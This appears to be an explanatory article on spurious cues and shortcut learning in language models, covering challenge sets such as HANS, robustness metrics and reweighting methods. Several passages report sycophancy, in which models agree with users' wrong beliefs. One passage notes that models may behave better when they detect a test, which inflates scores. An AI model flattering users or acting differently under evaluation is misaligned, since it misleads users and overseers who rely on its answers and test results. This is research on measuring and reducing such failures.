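# Training language models to ignore spurious cues: methods, robustness gains and their limits

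## What a spurious cue is and why models learn to use it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions and follow instructions. A *spurious cue* is a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in some data, or that pushes the model towards an answer, without making that answer right. The *core signal* is the part of the input that determines the right answer to the task as its designers intend it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue. Language models often reach the right answer through shortcuts, which are easy to miss because they work as long as the cue and the answer occur together. Researchers have developed a range of training methods to stop models from depending on them.

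Suppose a model has to judge from a restaurant review whether the customer was happy. The core signal is what the customer says about the food and service. If happy customers in the training data tend to mention the "ambiance" and unhappy ones do not, the word becomes a spurious cue, and the model can learn the shortcut "ambiance means happy". This shortcut fails on a review that praises the ambiance and then describes food poisoning.

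Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) created this case deliberately. They filtered real reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and all others had a rating of 0 to 2. They also tagged each review with its topics to make the correlation easier to learn. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on these reviews. On test reviews with the correlation reversed, it performed much worse than the same model trained without the correlation.

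Whether a word or any other feature is a spurious cue depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious when the feature is not among those relevant to the intended task. Its running example is a set of photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background often indicates which type of bird is shown. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the core signal and the feathers would be the spurious cue. Some of these correlations exist in the world (water birds do live near water), while others come only from how the data was collected.

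*Ordinary training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model to minimise the average error over all training examples. In symbols, it looks for the model f with the smallest (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a *group* as the set of examples that share one label and one value of the cue, such as the unhappy reviews that mention ambiance. The formula has no term for the cue, so a model can fail a small group completely while barely raising its average error. This is why researchers also report worst-group accuracy.

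### Correlations in the data and text in the prompt

Like the ambiance example, many spurious cues in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, are correlations in training data. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed models of that period, mostly with under a billion parameters. These models tended to predict "contradiction" whenever a negation word such as "never" or "no" appeared, and they relied on word overlap between the two texts. Such cues came partly from the habits of the paid workers who wrote the examples. When they needed a sentence that followed from another, they seem to have simply deleted words from the original, so high overlap became correlated with the label "follows".

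The other kind of cue is in the prompt. When a user writes "I think the answer is B" or claims that most people chose B, the model moves towards B even though the question has not changed. *Sycophancy* is agreement with what the user appears to believe, even when it is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users simply stated them, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

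*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied 102 models from 17 companies, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that every one gave more considerations in favour of a person's initial leaning than against it. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is a weaker measure of sycophancy than agreement with a false claim, because a person's leaning can be sensible.

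Researchers can partly trace the effect in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the user's opinion entered the activations at the last position of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer there, and that it biased the retrieval.

The two kinds of cue overlap, because a correlation in the training data can make a model easier to mislead with text in the prompt. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the target response always praised it. The model then confirmed wrong solutions as well. Prompts can also contain correlations of their own. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024)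 distinguishes the preferences a model already has from the shortcuts it picks up from worked examples in the prompt.

The distinction still matters for training because natural text rarely comes in pairs that differ only in the cue. With a prompt cue, a developer can create such a pair by writing the same question without the added text (a *clean prompt*) and with it (a *cued prompt*), and usually knows that the answer should stay the same.

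Several stages of training can teach a model to follow a cue. The model is first pre-trained on raw text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example prompts with target responses. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and makes the preferred kind more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning, among other things, to improve the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

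Language models can become sycophantic before preference training, the stage usually blamed for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Later training still increased sycophancy in some cases. In OLMo 3 7B, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

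### A thousand reviews

A shortcut can be the best rule available, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. A cue word agrees with the label 95% of the time, because it occurs in 475 of the positive reviews and 25 of the negative ones. The model's reading of the content agrees with the label 90% of the time, because the model misreads irony and mixed verdicts. Assume also that, for a given label, errors in the cue and errors in the model's reading are independent.

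| | Content points to the right label | Content points to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue points to the right label** | 855 | 95 |
| **Cue points to the wrong label** | 45 | 5 |

The cue and the content conflict in 140 reviews. The cue is right in 95 of these and the content in 45. A model that always follows the cue makes 50 errors in total, and one that always follows the content makes 100.

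The same result can be expressed in log-odds, which give the weight of each piece of evidence. The cue has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 and the content ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20. Because the two are independent given the label, their weights add. When they agree, the total is 5.14, or 99.4% confidence. When they conflict, the difference favors the cue's label by about 0.75, or 68% confidence. The content therefore changes the model's confidence but never its answer, so the rule with the fewest errors is to follow the cue every time.

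That rule scores 95% on new data of the same kind, 50% on data where the cue occurs at random, and 5% on data where the correlation reverses. A rule that uses only the content scores 90% in all three cases. Splitting the original 1,000 reviews by label and by whether they contain the word already reveals the failure, because the rule misclassifies all 25 negative reviews with the word and all 25 positive reviews without it.

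Ordinary training found the best rule for the data here, given how well the model reads. Steinmann and colleagues list this among the causes of shortcuts, noting that the relevant features can be noisier than the spurious ones. Better reading can therefore remove a shortcut without any change to the data. If the model read the content correctly 97% of the time, the content would be worth 3.48 and would outweigh the cue whenever the two conflicted.

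The older evidence on model size is mixed. Du and colleagues report that among language models of the BERT generation, from around 2019, larger models lost less accuracy on data from a different source. Song and colleagues report that larger models are, if anything, more prone to shortcuts when they learn from examples in the prompt.

### Simple features and starved gradients

In the review example, the model relies on the cue because it predicts better, but networks also rely on simple cues that predict worse than other features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. They gave small networks one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex ones that were each right 100% of the time. The networks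 scored about 95%. Scrambling all the complex features did not change their accuracy, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

These data were synthetic, but models trained on text face the same kind of choice. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that specific words, sentence templates, style or topic can each be enough to predict a single example.

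Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the importance of simplicity depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, and each example it predicts imperfectly adds some more. Models use a simple cue when the data set is small, and switch to the more complex intended rule once the bits it saves across all examples exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. If that rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. Networks trained on images of coloured digits changed features in the order this account predicts. More data would not solve the problem with the 1,000 reviews, however, because the cue there is the better predictor at any data set size.

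*Gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), concerns the order in which a model learns things. At each training step, with the usual loss, each example pushes on the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. At the start of training, this probability is 0.5 for each of the 1,000 reviews. The content indicates the right label in 900 reviews and the wrong one in 100, so the net push towards using the content is 0.5 × (900 − 100) = 400.

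Now suppose the model learns the cue first and assigns 95% probability to the label it indicates. The 950 reviews where the cue is right each push with a strength of only 0.05, and the other 50 with a strength of 0.95. The net push towards the content falls to 0.8 × (47.5 + 47.5) = 76, less than a fifth of what it was. Learning the easy feature has removed most of the error from which the model could have learned the harder one.

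*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. It borrows a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network that learns to read the arrows has no errors left to learn chess from. The paper's best-known experiment used coloured digits, and the ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on test images with the colour correlation reversed. That result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images and shape in only about 75%, so a model that minimised error perfectly would have followed colour too.

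In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a simple two-layer network learns a spurious cue first. In their setup, the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, and a third input serves as the cue. The network learns the cue exponentially fast, which then hinders learning of the true rule. When exceptions to the cue are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the cue and to zero on the exceptions. When the correlation is weaker, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the cue.

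A shortcut can sometimes help a model learn the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. When the shortcut matched the answer in half of the examples, and so carried no information, none of the 30 runs of a two-layer model learned the true rule. When it matched in 90%, 23 of the 30 runs did. This is probably because once the model got the majority right using the shortcut, nearly all the remaining training signal came from the exceptions, which favour the true rule. One-layer models showed the opposite effect and got stuck on the shortcut. The result probably does not extend to cases like the reviews, because the true rule in this task always gives the right answer, while the content of the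 reviews does not.

### Why one fixed correlation cannot reveal the intended feature

The table of 1,000 reviews doesn't show which feature is the content and which is the cue. If the two names were swapped, the counts would describe an equally possible task, in which the 95% feature is the intended one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, for any data set of inputs and labels that contains a spurious correlation, some other process would produce exactly the same data with different intended features.

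Two tasks used coloured digits whose shape matched the label 75% of the time in training and whose colour matched it 85% of the time. Shape was the intended feature in one task and colour in the other. At test time, the unintended feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% on the shape task and 80.1% on the colour task. A method designed to find stable features without being told where each example came from scored 67.2% and 17.8%, because its built-in preference for shape helped on the shape task and hurt on the colour task.

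Knowing the source of each training image broke the tie. The images came from two sources, and the strength of the spurious correlation differed between them (80% and 90% in the shape task) while the intended one stayed the same. A method that was given each image's source, and looked for a rule that held equally well in both, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. With one source and one fixed correlation, there is no such difference to find. The problem is even harder when the cue always matches the label. The version of the ambiance data in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) keeps only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not, which leaves two of the four groups empty.

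So every method for removing shortcuts requires a judgement that the training data do not contain. Reweighting needs group labels, or a guess at them. Adding counterexamples requires someone who knows the right answer when the cue misleads. Training on clean and cued prompts assumes that the added text should not matter. In some methods, the judgement is an implicit assumption, for instance that whatever a model learns first is the cue. That assumption often holds, but Lin and colleagues' colour task shows that it need not always.

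### Features that a model needs but cannot rely on alone

Models should not ignore some of the cues that are called spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that the term covers two very different kinds of feature. A film director's name may correlate with positive reviews, but swapping the name does not change a review's verdict. The word "not" correlates with contradiction in natural language inference, and the label does depend on it. If a text describes a sum that keeps growing, "it will not grow" contradicts the text, and removing "not" removes the contradiction.

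They make the difference precise with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is how often, among examples that have both the feature and the label, the label would change if the feature were replaced. The *probability of sufficiency* is how often, among examples that have neither, adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name is low on both, so it is irrelevant. Negation and word overlap are high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a reader needs them along with the rest of the sentence. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) examines a stricter view, in which every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious and a model would therefore have to treat "not" like the director's name.

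Joshi and colleagues showed this difference by training a model (RoBERTa-large, from 2019) only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, after balancing the labels so that the feature no longer predicted them. When the feature was a meaningless "!!" at the end of a sentence, the model did about as well on the kind of example it had not seen as on the kind it had. When the feature was high word overlap, it did poorly on low-overlap sentences, which call for different knowledge. Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representations also reduced its accuracy on the task considerably, while erasing the exclamation marks reduced it only slightly.

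A user's stated opinion can be either a spurious cue or a useful one. It has no bearing on the answer to an arithmetic problem, yet a user who objects to a wrong answer may well be right. In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues separately counted the cases where pushback moves a model from a wrong answer to a correct one and the cases where it makes the model give up a correct answer. A model that learned to disregard users altogether would stop giving up correct answers in response to pushback, but it would also stop correcting its wrong ones.

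## How robustness is tested and scored

Researchers usually test a model by splitting one dataset at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. A shortcut still works on such a test, as in the example of the 1,000 reviews. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake news and sarcasm detection, where the length of a text can give away its label. It recommends also testing on a second dataset and checking how much of the accuracy comes from length.

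Hiding half of the input is a quick way to find out whether a dataset contains cues. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and it reached 89.4% accuracy. A model of the same kind that never saw the premises reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. SNLI therefore contains strong cues, but this result doesn't show whether the model that saw both sentences relied on them. Robustness tests check this by changing how the cue relates to the answer.

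### Challenge sets and HANS

A *challenge set* is a test set in which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. Sometimes filtering is enough to make one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* built a challenge set of 4,279 test cases by keeping only the restaurant reviews that broke the link between "ambiance" and a good rating.

Natural counterexamples to a spurious cue are often too rare to test whether a model relies on it. MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 sentence pairs, has 2,158 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and the hypothesis follows, but only 261 such pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, therefore used templates to generate a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts that each lead a model to answer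 that the hypothesis follows.

| Shortcut: the hypothesis follows if... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap:** all its words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| **Subsequence:** it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| **Constituent:** it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

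HANS has ten templates for each of three shortcuts and 1,000 sentence pairs per template, for a total of 30,000 pairs. Each shortcut gives the right label on five of its templates and the wrong label on the other five. HANS uses only two labels, "entailment" (the hypothesis follows) and "non-entailment", so guessing scores 50%.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the half of the test examples where this was right and mostly scored below 10% on the other half. *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019) notes that the overall score of about 50% looks like guessing but hides a very consistent error. BERT never recognised that "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge".

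HANS is harder for people than MNLI, but people make different errors from models. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on both labels (75% and 77%), and three linguists averaged 97%.

### Items written to fool a model

HANS covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid people to find a model's weaknesses. A worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw the model's prediction. The worker kept trying until the model made a mistake or the tries ran out (five in the first round, ten later). At least two other people then checked the label.

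One passage, for example, defined a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike a ranged weapon. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model answered that the statement followed from it. The researchers ran three rounds. For each new round, they trained a stronger model, partly on items from earlier rounds.

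Scores on such a set depend heavily on which model the writers were trying to fool. The BERT model from the first round scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only its mistakes. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scored 47.6% there. This gap is weak evidence that RoBERTa is more robust, because on the second and third rounds, which the writers wrote against RoBERTa models, it scored 25.4% and 22.1%, while BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8%. These four scores are all below the 33% that guessing would give.

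In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the model answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. To make Adversarial SQuAD, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence that shares words with the question but does not answer it. According to *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), they changed the names and some other words in the question, invented a false answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the two into a statement. If the question is where an inventor moved in 1880 and the answer is Prague, the new sentence might be that somebody else moved to Chicago in 1881. A model that looks for the sentence most similar to the question will answer "Chicago".

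This construction introduces its own spurious cues. The distracting sentence comes last, so a model trained on such items can learn that the last sentence is unlikely to contain the answer. It would then pass the test without any improvement in comprehension.

### Small edits, other sources and reversed cues

A *contrast set* consists of a test item and slightly edited versions of it, which usually have a different correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write such edits for ten datasets, usually taking one to three minutes per edit. One item, from a dataset about the order of events, is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing only "once" to "before" reverses the order of events.

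The main score is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. If each set has two versions with opposite labels, a model that looks only at the words they share will give both the same answer, so its accuracy will be 50% and its consistency 0%. On DROP, which requires arithmetic on facts from a paragraph, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, with a consistency of 39.0%. On film reviews, a model's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about the same on both (94.3% and 93.9%). A model that fails a contrast set has the wrong rule near that item, but a model that passes may still have a wrong rule because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can write every possible edit.

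Researchers can also take test data from a different source than the training data. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does this for five tasks in a benchmark called BOSS. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets. For sentiment analysis, the model trains on Amazon product reviews, and one of the test sets is DynaSent, a collection of sentences designed to mislead ordinary sentiment models. "I wanted to love this place" would be an example, because it contains a positive word but expresses disappointment. A drop in accuracy on DynaSent therefore reflects both the new source and the deliberately hard sentences, and does not show which cue misled the model.

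Yuan and colleagues found that small models trained on a task did better than the prompted large models of 2023 on data from the same source as their training data, while the large models did better on data from other sources. They also complained that earlier tests of this kind were too easy, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites similar criticism.

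Shortcut suites give researchers more control, because they plant a cue in the training data and reverse its correlation with the label at test time. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a suite with seven types of cue, from single words to writing style and the topics a review mentions. For the simplest type, they inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews, as in "Honestly, awesome mouthfeel". The word's probability rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews, and fell from 100% to 0% in the reversed test set. BERT's accuracy fell from 63.4% with the original correlation to 36.4% with the reversed one. When the same word was used in a dataset of emotions, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%.

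Some cues in the suite are less obvious. In one version, a review opens by naming either a country or a city, and the test uses names that were not in the training data. BERT's score on Yelp still fell from 65.0% to 38.1%, so it had learned the category, not just the names. Among Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones were not reliably more robust, though all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

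### Scores for groups

*Worst-group accuracy* measures how well a model does where a cue misleads it most. With n_g examples in group g, it is

min over g of (1/n_g) × (number of correct answers in g).

Suppose a test set has two large groups of 450 reviews each, where the cue agrees with the label, and two small groups of 50 each, where it does not. A model gets 441 and 432 right in the large groups and 35 and 20 in the small ones. Its average accuracy is 92.8%, but its worst-group accuracy is 20/50 = 40%. The worst-group figure is also much less certain. With only 50 examples, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

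CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, shows a similar gap. It has 16 groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or gender. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that BERT scored 92.6% on average after ordinary training but 59.0% in its worst group.

### Scores for clean and cued prompts

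Paired prompts let researchers compare a model's answers to the same question. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) built a suite with nine kinds of cue. One puts a black square next to every right answer in the worked examples and next to a wrong option in the final question. Another adds the irrelevant fact that option B begins with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet.

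Their *biased reasoning rate* (BRR) is

BRR = P(the cued wrong option | cued prompt) − P(the same option | clean prompt).

The subtraction matters because a model sometimes picks that option even without the cue. If it does so on 12 of 100 questions without the cue and on 40 with it, the BRR is 28%. If training changes these numbers to 11 and 18, the BRR is 7%, and the *BRR ratio*, the rate after training divided by the rate before, is 7/28 = 0.25. The tested model, GPT-3.5, had a BRR of 14% for the irrelevant fact, 23% for a user's suggested answer and 67% for an argument for a wrong option.

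A ratio below 1 does not by itself show that a method works, because extra training without cues can also lower it. Chua and colleagues also trained a control model on prompts without cues, using its own answers to those prompts. Its ratio averaged 0.88 on the eight cues other than the suggested answer, a reduction of about an eighth in the effect.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, measure the *robustness rate*, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without the cue. A model that always picks option A would score 100%, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy. The paper also reports results separately for cues that point to the right answer and cues that point to a wrong one.

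Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, count the direction of each change. For question x, let b(x) be 1 if the model picks the cued option with the cue present and 0 otherwise, and let u(x) be the same for the clean prompt. Then, averaging over all questions:

- switch rate towards the cue = mean of max(0, b(x) − u(x))
- switch rate away from the cue = mean of max(0, u(x) − b(x))
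- total switch rate = mean of |b(x) − u(x)|

The reason for counting question by question is that two opposite effects can cancel out. In this example with 100 questions, the cue changes every answer:

| | Picks the cued option with the cue | Picks another option with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks the cued option without the cue** | 0 | 50 |
| **Picks another option without the cue** | 50 | 0 |

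The model picks the cued option on 50 questions under each prompt, so the two *marginal rates* (the overall rates for each prompt) are equal and the BRR is zero. Yet it switches towards the cue on 50% of questions and away from it on the other 50%, for a total switch rate of 100%. With one answer per prompt, the BRR always equals the rate of switching towards the cue minus the rate of switching away from it.

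A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that most people had chosen a particular option, which was in fact wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%, but its robustness rate, the share of answers that stayed the same, was 60.3%, so 39.7% had changed. Each question had two options, so if every response named one of them, about 21.3% of answers switched from right to wrong and 18.4% from wrong to right.

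The model switched away from the claimed answer on 18.4% of questions, but the claim about other people is unlikely to have caused all of these switches. Many of these answers would probably have changed between two runs of the clean prompt too. If a model picks the cued option 20% of the time under both prompts and the cue has no effect, independent samples will still show 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of answers switching towards the cue and 16% switching away. Marginal rates can hide real effects, but switch rates can also include random changes. Running the clean prompt twice shows how much of the switching is random.

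### Finding cues that nobody suspected

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. For classifiers, *UNMASK* automates the search for cues and then checks whether a given model uses the ones it finds. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.

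A statistical test then keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a second part. It measures each pattern's strength with an *odds ratio*, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, the ratio is 2.86. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions (odds of 0.5), then about 59% of the pairs with it are contradictions.

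A pattern can predict a label without the model using it. *UNMASK* therefore first looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often. For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o edits real examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect is

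Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text).

If removing "never" lowers the model's probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.62, the change in probability (Δp) is −0.18. A pattern counts as a cue that the model uses if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold.

On MNLI, the search ended with ten patterns, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One combination, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model relied on it. For film reviews, the patterns were mostly words like "great", and none of the 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed. This is a useful check on the method because such words express the verdict itself, and a model that reads the review should not change its answer if an edit keeps the verdict in other words.

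An audit found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the right answer. An edit often removes several patterns at once, so Δp is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The method also misses cues such as topic or style, which are hard to write as a line of code. On CivilComments it recovered six of the eight identities without identity labels, but not "male" or "female". Groups built from its patterns worked about as well for retraining as hand-labelled groups.

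### How scores can mislead

Random variation between training runs can produce a large gain on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs with full word overlap and the label "non-entailment", it ranged from 5% to 55%, and on sentences with subject and object swapped it ranged from 0% to 66%. Selecting the best of these runs by HANS score could make ordinary training look like a successful robustness method. Because of this variation, comparing one run of a new method with one run of ordinary training provides almost no evidence that the new method works.

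Choosing a method's settings by their score on the challenge set creates the same problem and also gives the method information about the cue that it would not have in practice. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) avoided this by using only training data. Its method needs a deliberately weak model to identify examples that a shortcut can solve. The researchers chose one that got 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen right and was highly confident in over 90% of its predictions.

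Choosing a model by its ordinary, in-distribution accuracy can also discard the most robust one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases in which accuracy out of distribution falls as accuracy in distribution rises. A separate challenge set with different cues would be a better basis for the choice, but someone would have to build it.

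Training that raises scores on one challenge set can lower them on other datasets. Utama and colleagues took a model whose training targeted word overlap, the cue in HANS, and tested it on four other inference datasets. It scored higher than an ordinarily trained model on two of them, by 1.2 and 1.4 points, and lower on the other two, by 0.5 and 0.6.

A model may also do better on a challenge set simply because it is better at the task. *Effective robustness* corrects for this by subtracting the score one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy:

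effective robustness = accuracy out of distribution − accuracy expected from in-distribution accuracy.

The expected challenge-set score comes from a line through the results of many ordinary models. Suppose that models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 50% on a challenge set, and models with 90% score 65%. If a method raises a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 90% and its challenge-set score from 50% to 65%, the model gains 15 points on the challenge set, but its effective robustness is zero. If its challenge-set score rose to 72% instead, its effective robustness would be 7 points. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) similarly attributes its best score on Adversarial SQuAD largely to higher accuracy on ordinary questions.

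The correction depends on a clear trend between the two kinds of accuracy. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a roughly linear relation overall, but an extremely weak one for two datasets that test whether sentences or questions mean the same thing. The expected score on tasks like these is therefore little more than a guess.

If a test includes only cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, a model can score well by using the opposite shortcut. For example, a model that always answers "non-entailment" gets 100% on the half of HANS that ordinary models fail. Training on counterexamples can partly produce this bias. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added pairs like those in HANS to the training data but left out passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, BERT scored 0% on those sentences, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

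Paired prompts have the same weakness if the cue always points to a wrong answer, as in the tests by Chua and colleagues. A model that avoids whatever the user suggests would score better than one that ignores the suggestion. Testing with cues that point to the right answer as well as cues that point to a wrong one exposes such rules. Qwen3-4B, for instance, chose the right answer 92.3% of the time when that answer came first and 41.0% when it came second.

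Scores on the older test sets are now of little use for judging the strongest models. The 2026 results in *UNMASK* are for BERT and RoBERTa, which scored about 52% and 74% on HANS after ordinary training. With a method that raised its HANS score to 64%, BERT scored between 23% and 30% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which is below chance. Studies of newer models rely more on paired prompts. Imran and colleagues, for example, added cues to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge.

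HANS and Adversarial NLI have been public since 2019, so current models may well have been trained on them. A high score on an old challenge set like these may therefore reflect memorization. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of this kind of leak in mathematics, where models scored higher on public benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished questions, and the gap was larger for models more likely to reproduce the benchmark's examples.

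Even new items can be recognisable as a test. The sentences in HANS follow 30 templates about doctors, lawyers and actors, and few users would put a black square beside one of their options. If a model ignores cues more often when it detects a test, its score will overstate its robustness in normal use. Taking cues from real conversations would reduce this risk but make it harder to know what the model would have answered without them.

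## Changing how much each training example counts

Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, so in the set of 1,000 reviews, the 950 that fit the cue have more total influence on the model than the 50 that contradict it. One family of methods leaves the data unchanged but gives the exceptions more weight, so that getting them right lowers the training loss more.

### Methods that use group labels

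The cue predicts the correct label in two groups of 475 reviews and the wrong label in two groups of 25. To give each group a total weight of 250, a developer multiplies the errors in the large groups by 250/475, or about 0.53, and those in the small groups by 250/25 = 10. By weight, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones now contain the cue word, so its log-odds fall from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The log-odds for the content stay at 2.20, so the best rule is to follow the content.

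This lowers accuracy by five points on new data of the same kind, where the cue did help. The training signal also gets noisier, because the 50 exceptions now carry half of the total weight. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), the weighted set is only about as informative as 190 equally weighted reviews. A cruder alternative, *subsampling*, discards reviews at random until every group has 25, which leaves 100.

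*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average error with the error in the worst group. Their method looks for the model f that minimises

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights start equal and add up to 1. At every step, groups with a high current loss L_g gain weight:

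q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g) / Σₕ q_h · exp(ηL_h).

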